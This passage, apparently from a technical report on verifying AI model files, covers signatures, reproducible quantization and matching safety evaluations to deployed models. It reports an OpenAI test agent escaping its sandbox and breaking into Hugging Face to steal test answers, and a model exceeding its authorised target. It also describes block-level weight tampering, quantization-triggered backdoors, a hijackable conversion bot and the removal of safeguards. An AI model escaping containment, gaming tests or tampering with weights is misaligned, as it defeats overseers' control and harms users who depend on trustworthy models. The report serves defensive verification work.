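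In the strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if its signature were wrong or missing, or if the verification software failed. Missing signatures must be rejected because an intruder who can replace a model can usually delete the signature beside it. The same intruder could still stop new servers from starting, which Kliukovkin considers better than letting them run the replaced model. A milder mode would only issue warnings while a company prepared its existing models, and would provide no protection.

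In July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal and had not added it to the software. The digest check didn't yet work well with Hugging Face references that can move, such as `main`. Kliukovkin wrote both the proposal and the study, so the favourable overhead figures come from someone who wants KServe to adopt the proposal, but the raw data and test software are public.

A company can also package a model as a container image, which Kubernetes' existing signature tools can check, although they may need extra configuration. KServe has accepted Kliukovkin's code for loading such images directly. Some companies may package models this way for speed alone. On a machine that already held the 140-gigabyte image, a new copy of the model was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when the server had to download the files again.

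The insurance team can start checking its files without waiting for any of this. Its script for filling the mirror can verify example-lab's signature, and the production server can compare the files with the approved manifest each time it starts. If example-lab doesn't sign its models, the team can make a manifest of the March files and sign it with the company's own key. That signature would show the people running the server which files their colleagues approved, though it wouldn't prove that example-lab made the model.

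### Signatures when the hub is under attack

An intruder inside a hub could change both a model and the digest displayed beside it, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for judging signatures. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws when an agent in the test escaped its restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the whole attack to 9–13 July. The agent spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

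This second account was firmer than the company's first statement, on 16 July, in which it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test, and "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected."

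Hugging Face used digests for part of its investigation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agent had gained permission to change some of the company's source code. Investigators found no unauthorised changes, and the published container images and software packages matched their expected digests. The match is strong evidence against tampering if the expected digests were stored somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

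Hugging Face didn't explain in its first statement how it checked the public models, and noze's summary of the second account mentions no similar comparison for them. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions and may have relied on those. Tampering with models seems unlikely, since the agent was looking for test answers and nobody has reported an altered model. But the public evidence comes almost entirely from Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no published results from outside investigators as of 16 August.

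A signature would have let users check a model without relying on the hub's investigation. If example-lab had signed `heron-8b` in February with a key kept on its own computers, and the insurance team had recorded the expected signer, the team could have downloaded the files again on 14 July and verified them. An intruder at Hugging Face could have deleted the signature or restored an older signed release, but could not have made a valid signature for altered weights.

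The team's March digests would have worked equally well for checking the March version. Signatures are more useful for files a team hasn't seen before. A company that first downloaded `heron-8b` on 12 July would have had no earlier digest to compare against, and a digest recorded that day would only have matched whatever the hub was serving. The company could have checked its first download if it had example-lab's signature and had got the signer's name from outside the hub.

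This advantage depends on keeping the signing key away from the hub. If Hugging Face signed models for their publishers with a key on its own servers, an intruder might be able to use that key too. The agents in the July break-in obtained a stored secret containing 136 keys. No published account links these keys to model signing, but their theft shows how much one break-in can expose. For the same reason, a publisher who uses Sigstore should sign in through a provider other than the hub. The public log is also outside the hub's systems, so example-lab could still show that it had signed the February release before the break-in, even if the intruder deleted the signature file.

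## Tracing quantized and converted copies to their source

Example-lab's signature covers only the files that example-lab listed, and many people who run `heron-8b` never download those files. Suppose the insurance company also wants the model on laptops in its branch offices. The original uses 16 bits for each of its eight billion weights, or about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for most laptops. On the hub, an employee finds `quick-quants/heron-8b-GGUF` (invented for this example), a five-gigabyte version by somebody with no connection to example-lab. Its digest doesn't appear in example-lab's manifest, but that isn't suspicious in itself, because shrinking a model this much requires rewriting nearly all its numbers.

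Many people who run models on their own computers use copies like this. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide count of 155,423 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, which typically runs compressed GGUF files. Volunteers or the operators of a model library make most of these files, and the files' names don't reliably indicate their contents. Patodiya found that one compressed version of the small model Phi-3.5-mini in Ollama's official library was byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names. Another upload contained the same weights but had a different digest.

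Two files with the same label can also differ. IBM and an independent uploader known as bartowski both publish conversions of `granite-4.2-3b` labelled Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's standard four-bit settings. IBM's *gguf*, the public project that converts the company's Granite models, lists llama.cpp release b9850 for this model, while bartowski used release b10603 and a customised recipe.

### What goes into a quantized file

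Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights at lower precision. The common GGUF formats divide the weights into blocks and store a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. The program running the model multiplies each whole number by its block's scale to recover an approximate weight.

If a small block has the weights 0.12, −0.31 and 0.07, a scale of 0.05 gives the nearest whole numbers 2, −6 and 1, which convert back to 0.10, −0.30 and 0.05. A scale of 0.06 gives 2, −5 and 1, which convert back to 0.12, −0.30 and 0.06, so it fits this block better. Real blocks are larger, and the quantizing program searches for a scale that keeps the total error small.

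Some quantization errors do more damage than others, so a converter can first run the full model on sample text and record which weights matter most in its calculations. llama.cpp calls this record an importance matrix and uses it to decide which errors to avoid. Choosing the sample text and making the matrix is called calibration.

| Input | What it affects | What somebody repeating the conversion needs |
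|---|---|---|
| Source weights | The numbers to be rounded | The full-precision file |
| Recipe | The precision of each tensor | The format of every tensor, which a label such as Q4_K_M may not fully describe |
| Calibration data | Which rounding errors the program tries hardest to avoid | The exact importance matrix, if the converter used one |
| Software build | How the program rounds during its own calculations | The release, compiler settings and sometimes the processor type |
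| Template, tokenizer and metadata | How text enters and leaves the model | The versions that the converter packed into the file |

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

Quick-quants could sign its file too. A valid signature would prove that the file came from quick-quants, but not that quick-quants had started from `heron-8b` or had done nothing except quantize it. A dishonest converter could retrain the model to give customers bad advice, then quantize and sign the result, and the signature would still be valid.

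Example-lab's signature can't settle the matter either, because it covers the original weights and the laptop has only the rounded ones. To connect the two, somebody has to repeat the conversion on the original weights and compare the result with the laptop's copy. Programmers already do this for ordinary software with reproducible builds, in which an outsider compiles the published source code and checks that the result is identical to the distributed program. Over 96% of packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, have been reproducible in its continuous tests.

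### Rebuilding the most popular files

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many quantized models an outsider could check this way. Their Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of examined files that someone else can rebuild bit for bit. They sampled the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

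For each repository, the researchers chose one representative file and read its header and the model's description. None of the 198 repositories passed the test, which required the publisher to make the source weights and any importance matrix available and to record the quantizing software's version and build environment.

The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a publisher could pass only by describing it elsewhere. Nineteen of the 198 model descriptions gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant rounding setting. The source weights and calibration data were much easier to find. Both were available for 148 repositories (75%), although this figure sometimes counts the parent of a fine-tuned model as its source. If the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file, the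 number fell to 111 (56%).

A file with missing records may still be reproducible, so Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files from each of four bartowski repositories: a Q4_K_M file and a Q8_0 file, which uses about eight bits per weight. These repositories disclose more than most, including the full-precision file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai compared the digest of each tensor and ignored the metadata, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's local file path there.

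Using only the published information and llama.cpp's standard recipes, the researchers rebuilt one of the eight files. With two further settings, they rebuilt seven on an x86 machine. One of those settings was the full recipe. Bartowski had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does, which users couldn't tell from the label. But the file's header lists the format of every tensor, so the researchers could copy the recipe from there. They tested this on all 23 published versions of the smallest model, and all of them matched with the copied recipe but none with the standard one.

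The other setting controls how the compiler handles some arithmetic. It made no difference on the x86 machine, where recent releases already use the right behaviour, but it was necessary on a Mac with an arm64 processor. Five of the eight files matched on the Mac. In two of the others, one tensor stored blocks of zeros with different codes that stood for the same numbers.

The only file that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce was a Q4_K_M version of a seven-billion-parameter model. They tried six configurations, and the closest matched 170 of 339 tensors. The file was made with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The file may well be authentic, but this test can't confirm it.

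Calibration was harder to reproduce than quantization. Liu and Tsai recalculated one importance matrix from the same text with the same llama.cpp release. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.006%. When they quantized the model with their own matrix instead of bartowski's, 141 of 335 tensors changed. A converter who wants others to be able to check the result therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just the text used to calculate it.

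### Why the same recipe gives different bytes

Computers store most fractions approximately and round as they calculate. A processor computing a × b + c can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or combine the two steps and round only once. In compiler terminology, combining the steps is called floating-point contraction.

The calculation 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 shows the difference with three-digit numbers. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, but if the processor doesn't round until the end, the answer is 0.0088.

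When two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can make a quantizing program choose and store a different one, which may also change some of the block's whole numbers. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on a Mac and a Linux PC with default settings, and three of the four results differed between the machines. Repeating the work on the same machine with the same program always gave identical files. When they turned contraction off on both machines, all four formats matched.

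The problem also occurs outside AI. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a report on the software site of the mobile-telephone standards organisation 3GPP, describes how Apple's compiler began contracting floating-point operations by default in version 14, which broke bit-exact output on Macs. One suggested fix is the compiler flag that Liu and Tsai used.

Turning contraction off had almost no effect on quality in the one case measured. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off in llama.cpp's quantizing code was still open in September 2026.

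### A manifest for the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the file, as well as the file itself. For quick-quants it might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```text
source weights      heron-8b-f16.gguf, SHA-256 6ad812...
recipe              Q4_K_M, with the format of each tensor
importance matrix   SHA-256 7be410...
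software            llama.cpp b10603, x86-64, contraction off
other parts         template, tokenizer, metadata: SHA-256 c2095d...
```

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so the insurance company could look up the result without doing the work itself. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and rebuilds files across machines, but the signing and record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined don't require the importance matrix or enough detail about the build.

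The first line of the manifest needs its own check because `heron-8b-f16.gguf` isn't one of example-lab's files. A converter usually turns the developer's safetensors files into a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing them. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model and got an identical file, so a verifier can sometimes trace a copy back to the developer.

A successful rebuild proves that the listed inputs produce the file, but those inputs can be bad. A converter might choose calibration data to cause harm and record its digest correctly. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also prepare a full-precision model whose malicious behaviour stays hidden until somebody quantizes it. An honest rebuild would reproduce that behaviour exactly. The evidence for rebuilding also comes only from Qwen models and one Granite model, all quantized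 with llama.cpp on CPUs, and methods that run on GPUs may not give repeatable results.

### Shortcuts that miss small edits

Rebuilding a whole model takes time and a copy of the source weights, so a verifier might prefer to recalculate a random sample of blocks. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) used random sampling to check that a storage company still held a customer's file. Liu and Tsai applied the same arithmetic to quantized models.

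Suppose a dishonest converter has altered 100 of a file's 10,000 blocks. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered block, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the alterations is 0.99^300, or about 5%. By checking at most 3% of the file, the verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding an altered block, or slightly more if it never checks the same block twice.

The verifier needs many more checks when fewer blocks are altered. With ten altered blocks, it needs about 2,600 checks for the same 95% chance. With one, it needs 9,500, and 300 checks would succeed only 3% of the time. If m of N blocks are altered, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/m.

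Real models have far more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million, so finding one of 100 altered blocks with 95% probability could take about 810,000 checks. The verifier would also need authentic source weights for each sampled block. If example-lab had published only one digest for the whole source file, the verifier would have to download the entire file to authenticate those weights.

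An attacker may need to alter only a few blocks. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent a single token, which is a word or part of a word. In two of three trials, this made the model output that token next. These numbers occupy a few blocks out of millions, so a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

The same edit also evaded another shortcut, which is to rebuild the file on any available machine and tolerate small differences. A one-step change to a stored number was about twenty times larger than the typical difference between untampered rebuilds in the affected weights, so a statistical test could detect widespread tampering. But an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, or some two million edits in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, without the test distinguishing them from normal differences between machines.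 The targeted edit stayed below the test's threshold. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding wherever possible.

### Faithful copies that don't work

A file can match its rebuild exactly and still work badly. Patodiya tested 305 files of up to eight gigabytes in Ollama's official library, all from models that can write code. Seven of the files each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although more precise versions of the same models worked. When asked for a one-line function to measure the length of a text, one of the seven wrote a fluent introduction and the function's first lines but left out the code that measures the length.

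Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, without calibration. All five matched the library's files tensor for tensor, so the failures came from the recipe, not from damage or tampering. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing precision levels. But a smaller model from the same family still worked when quantized with the same uncalibrated recipe, so the recipe alone doesn't predict a failure.

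All seven failures were models with at most four billion parameters, quantized to roughly two or three bits per weight. A four-bit copy of `heron-8b` is therefore less likely to fail this badly, but a missing chat template could still lower its score. Two larger files from another uploader had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the correct template, their scores rose from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101 out of 164 tasks.

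### The conversion service of 2024

Hugging Face runs an official service that converts pickle files to safetensors. It doesn't quantize the weights, so their values should stay exactly the same. Anyone can submit a public repository, and the service's bot sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept or reject.

In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how a malicious model submitted for conversion could take over the conversion service, which was meant to make models safer. An attacker could then have used the official bot's name to send changes to any repository, or altered other people's models as the service converted them. Owners had little reason to doubt a security update from Hugging Face's own bot.

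The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in one popular Google model that included the bot's changes, but said somebody might already have compromised the service. Its researchers stopped once they had confirmed the problem, without taking the bot's access token, and told Hugging Face before publishing.

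Hugging Face still runs the service and has changed its code, but gives no date for the fix. The published code now loads pickle files with the restricted `weights_only=True` setting, compares every converted tensor with the original, and stops if they differ. This comparison catches mistakes, but it can't be relied on if an intruder controls the program that performs it. The owner of a repository converted before the fix can make the same comparison on a separate machine.

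Other hosted converters also call for some caution, especially with private models. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face and two similar platforms don't automatically delete temporary files between users' sessions in a hosted application. They also counted 139,475 applications built with outdated tools that had known security flaws.

### Choosing a copy for the laptops

Converting the model in-house is the best choice for the insurance team, because it already has the approved March files in its mirror. llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor, so the team doesn't need a GPU. It should turn contraction off, record the llama.cpp release and the full recipe, and keep the importance matrix with the finished file. A colleague can then repeat the conversion on another machine. If the results match, the team can sign the file with the company's key and send it to the laptops.

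The team should do this work on an isolated machine, since conversion software can have security flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a Transformers conversion script that could let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who used the script to convert a malicious model.

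If example-lab publishes its own quantized version, the team can avoid this work and stay with a publisher it has already checked. IBM publishes quantized versions of its Granite models, lists the software versions behind most of the conversions, and checks that each converted model starts and responds in llama.cpp. Such a check would catch a broken file, but not a model that had become worse at answering insurance letters. The team also has to pin the quantized repository separately and confirm that example-lab quantized the March weights and not a later version.

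Using a third-party copy is reasonable when example-lab offers nothing suitable and the team can't convert the model itself. The team should save the exact file, record its digest and read its template. If quick-quants has published enough information to rebuild the file, someone should try. If it hasn't, the team is trusting quick-quants as well as example-lab, and should treat the file as a new model.

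Patodiya's tool `quantcheck` can find badly broken files by giving a model 15 programming tasks, which takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer GPU. It flagged all seven failures in the Ollama library, and none of 66 sampled files that passed was non-functional. But the tasks involve only Python code, so the insurance team needs its own test. The team can give the original and the quantized copy the same past letters, using the software and template that the laptops will use, and compare the replies. It should also repeat the privacy tests, because quantization can change a model's safety results even when its replies still read well.

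## Tying safety evaluations to the deployed model

In its March report, the insurance team approved `example-lab/heron-8b`. The team had tested one set of files, running in one program with one set of instructions, and its finding about how often the replies revealed personal data applies to that combination. Anyone who relies on the report in June has to check whether the production server runs the same combination. Matching the model's name isn't enough, because the publisher may have overwritten the files since the test.

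### What to record with a result

The team can make its result traceable by keeping a short evaluation record. The record should identify the files by manifest digest and full commit hash. It should also describe how the team ran the model, because identical files can behave differently when run differently.

Precision needs to be recorded separately for the weights and for the key-value (KV) cache, where the serving software stores intermediate results for the text so far. Some servers compress this cache to save memory, which changes the model's calculations without changing any file in the manifest.

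The chat template is usually in the manifest, but a server can override it, and some templates insert a date. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, fixed the date in Llama's template to keep test runs comparable. The record must also include the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation. CAISI, a US government centre, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer.

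Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks each reply, can matter more than any of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of test runs "without production safeguards". Without those three words, a reader would assume the figure describes the product that customers use.

The table shows the team's record next to two later deployments. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened. The server loads the pinned March files, and the laptops use a copy that the team quantized itself.

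| Entry | March test | June server | Branch laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9–27 March | 15 June | 22 June |
| Manifest digest | `d27c58...` | `d27c58...` | `80be13...` |
| Revision | `3f9c1e...` | `3f9c1e...` | None, converted from `3f9c1e...` |
| Precision | 16-bit weights and cache | 16-bit weights, 8-bit cache | Q4_K_M weights, 16-bit cache |
| Chat template | `5e0c19...` | `5e0c19...` | Same text, inside the GGUF file |
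| System prompt | None | House style, no legal advice | House style, no legal advice |
| Serving software | Transformers 5.3.0, no randomness | vLLM 0.22.0, some randomness | llama.cpp b9850, some randomness |
| Added safeguards | None | Filter for policy numbers | None |

The pin has kept the server's files the same, but five of the eight entries have changed since March. Without the pin, the manifest digest might have changed too. The filter should reduce leaks and the system prompt may also help, but the added randomness could produce replies that never appeared in the tests. The March result is probably still a fair guide to the server, though only a new test can confirm it.

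The team should also keep its test letters and scoring rules, because a different test can reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The fine-tuned version was less harmful than the original on the benchmark SORRY-Bench but more harmful on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails.

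### Scores and approvals attached to the wrong model

A mismatch of this kind became public in April 2025, when Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported this as the released model's rank, then added a correction after noticing that Meta had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

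In a statement Willison quotes, LMArena named the tested model as `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental` and described it as customised for human preference. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policy and added the version from Hugging Face. That version, `Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct`, came in 32nd, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Longer and better-formatted answers can win votes, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* notes that the experimental version fell only to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

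LMArena measures what people like rather than safety, but a safety score could also come from a different model than the one released. Fewer people would notice, because safety tests rarely have a public ranking that outsiders can rerun. If Meta had published a manifest digest with its LMArena score, anyone who downloaded the released weights could have seen that they differed from the files tested.

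Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 without the required approval and withdrew it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* says the company's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had copied the files before the withdrawal and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face.

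Commercial hosts offered the model too. The page for DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) displays Microsoft's logo, the identifier `microsoft/WizardLM-2-7B` and a 40-character version hash dated 16 April 2024. A customer could easily assume that a model under Microsoft's name had passed Microsoft's checks. The hash would help the customer identify the files, but Microsoft had withdrawn them. Another host, OctoAI, ran its own test and published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. It served the model as `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned`, a name it planned to move to better models as they appeared, so the name could soon have referred to a model that the test didn't cover. Microsoft's missed test isn't evidence that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, but it meant that customers had no approval from Microsoft to rely on.

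Some publishers remove a model's safeguards on purpose. One method, abliteration, suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The examples in the article keep the base model's name, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1, and add a label. The publisher of one GLM-5.3 version advertises that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

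A company that finds "GLM-5.3" in its inventory could therefore apply that model's safety score to a version without safeguards. The tags help, but a less candid publisher could leave them out. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks and removed one in October, but its policy doesn't ban removing safeguards as such. The manifest digest is more reliable than the name or the tags.

### How ordinary changes affect safety

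Fine-tuning and quantization can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained it three times with different random seeds, then gave the original and fine-tuned models 291 harmful requests in each language. A second AI model, called a guard, flagged unsafe answers.

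The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but the researchers detected no change in English, so a company that retested only in English would have missed the problem. Removing the Korean training examples didn't prevent the rise.

The loss of safety was real, but the guard overstated it. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, each found a rise about 40–75% as large as the guard's. After fine-tuning, the guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless questions, so its figure probably reflected the model's new style in part.

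Kaya studied quantization with three chat models of three to four billion parameters and found two changes in opposite directions. One test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model carried on. According to an AI judge, the four-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B carried on for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and the four-bit version with 34.8%. The four-bit version also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so the change wasn't purely a gain in safety. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

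In both studies, random changes to the weights that were as large as the real ones had little effect on average. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and so is the ordinary quality of the replies. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality score held steady or improved. Seven of those nine were among the study's 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods for GPUs.

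A model can refuse less often, even with the same weight files, if the server compresses its KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested several models on 320 harmful requests at different cache precisions. The table shows the refusal rates for three of them.

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
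| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

With a three-bit cache, one model refused far fewer requests, one hardly changed and one refused more. Individual answers can also change while the overall refusal rate stays nearly the same. Another model, Mistral-7B, refused 35.6% of requests with the full cache and 33.4% with a four-bit cache, but with the four-bit cache it answered a fifth of the requests it had refused with the full one.

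### Deciding when to test again

No company can repeat three weeks of tests after every small change, and some evidence suggests that most small changes are harmless. In Kadadekar's study, an AI judge found that refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in any GGUF version at Q4_K_M or higher precision. In Kaya's study, two models that shifted in other four-bit versions did not shift in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five models' refusal rates for unethical medical requests ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% before quantization. That range was wider than any change quantization caused, so the choice of model mattered more than its precision.

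But the insurance team has already chosen its model and needs to know about its own copy, not the average one. Two of the five medical models lost a substantial part of their safety when quantized to four bits. Kadadekar still rejected one Q4_K_M version after further checks, and those tests didn't cover leaks of personal data, the team's main concern. The sensible way to limit the burden of retesting is to keep most retests short and save the long ones for changes that have caused trouble elsewhere.

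| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Only the machine, with every other entry the same | A digest comparison and a few sample replies |
| Only files the program never reads, such as the model's description | A comparison of the remaining digests |
| The serving software, system prompt or template, or a move to 8-bit weights or cache | A short paired test |
| Weights or cache at four bits or fewer | The full safety tests |
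| New weights, fine-tuning or an adapter | The full safety tests, in every language that customers use |
| A safeguard removed or replaced | Every test whose result depended on it |

The four-bit boundary is a judgement. The evidence on Q4_K_M alone might justify a short test, but a team that makes an exception for that format has to make sure nobody later applies it to AWQ. Each new fine-tuned version needs its own test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

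In a paired test, the team gives the same prompts to the approved version and the new one, then counts the changes in each direction. Some answers always change. Kaya's eight-bit versions received a different safety label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, yet the overall rates showed no detectable shift. A harmless change should produce about as many new failures as new successes. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the four-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B failed to fulfill 54 requests that the original had fulfilled, and fulfilled 13 that the original had not. If quantization had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

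A short test can miss rare failures because it uses few prompts. If none of 50 test letters produces a leak, the true leak rate could still be almost 6%, because at a 6% rate the chance of seeing no leaks in 50 letters is about 5% (0.94^50). With 300 letters and no leaks, the limit is about 1%. An insurer that answers thousands of letters a week would want the larger set.

Kadadekar also tried a screen that takes fewer resources and measures how much the openings of a model's refusals have changed. It flagged all ten versions with a serious or borderline hidden loss of safety and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. However, Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 versions, so another team would have to recalibrate it before using it to skip tests.

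### What published evaluations identify

Companies that can't run their own tests depend on other people's, which vary in how precisely they identify the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Fable is the public version with safeguards, Mythos is the same underlying model without them, and the card notes which one each test used. For several biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot trained without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. That was reasonable for measuring capability, but a customer shouldn't read those scores as a description of Fable. Customers couldn't use a digest anyway, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights.

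Outside evaluators sometimes can't test a model's final configuration. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the service switched to another model partway through some tasks, so evaluators had to score those tasks separately.

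Open-weight models should be easier to identify, since anyone can hash the files. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in newer notices from its parent agency, NIST) came close to fully identifying the model it tested. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It used the eight-bit version because the developer, Z.ai, appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI lists the types of GPU and says it used Z.ai's recommended settings and added no outside safeguards. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty setup, and it warns that tests through a hosted service might give different results.

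The assessment doesn't include a commit hash or digest, though CAISI could easily have added the hash in one line. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 in December can't confirm from the assessment that it has the files CAISI tested in July.

Timing can cause a similar gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. The evaluators ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Until then, a reader had to assume that the later download matched the hosted model.

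*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

On a hub, test results often appear in the model's description. The owner can replace the weights and leave the old scores in place, and an impostor can copy the scores, much as the publisher of the fake OpenAI model copied the real one's description. A publisher who wants to link a score to the tested files can't put a commit's hash in a results file added by that same commit, because the hash depends on the commit's contents. The publisher can instead give the hash of the earlier commit that contains the tested files, or the digest of a manifest that leaves out the results.

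European rules come closest to requiring a digest. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's standard *Model Documentation Form* has a "Model authenticity" entry for evidence of the model's origin, "where available", such as a secure hash for distributed files or a web address for a service.

The boxes beside this entry mark it as information for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only on request. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to its name and the names of its public versions, but not to the hash. This seems backwards, because the companies hold the files and could check them against the hash the same day. The form does not prevent a developer from publishing the hash.

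The form also covers few of the models on a hub. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list of signatories includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, Z.ai or Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the documentation commitment exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. If `heron-8b` is exempt, example-lab wouldn't have to fill in the form for it even after signing the code.

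### Attestable audits

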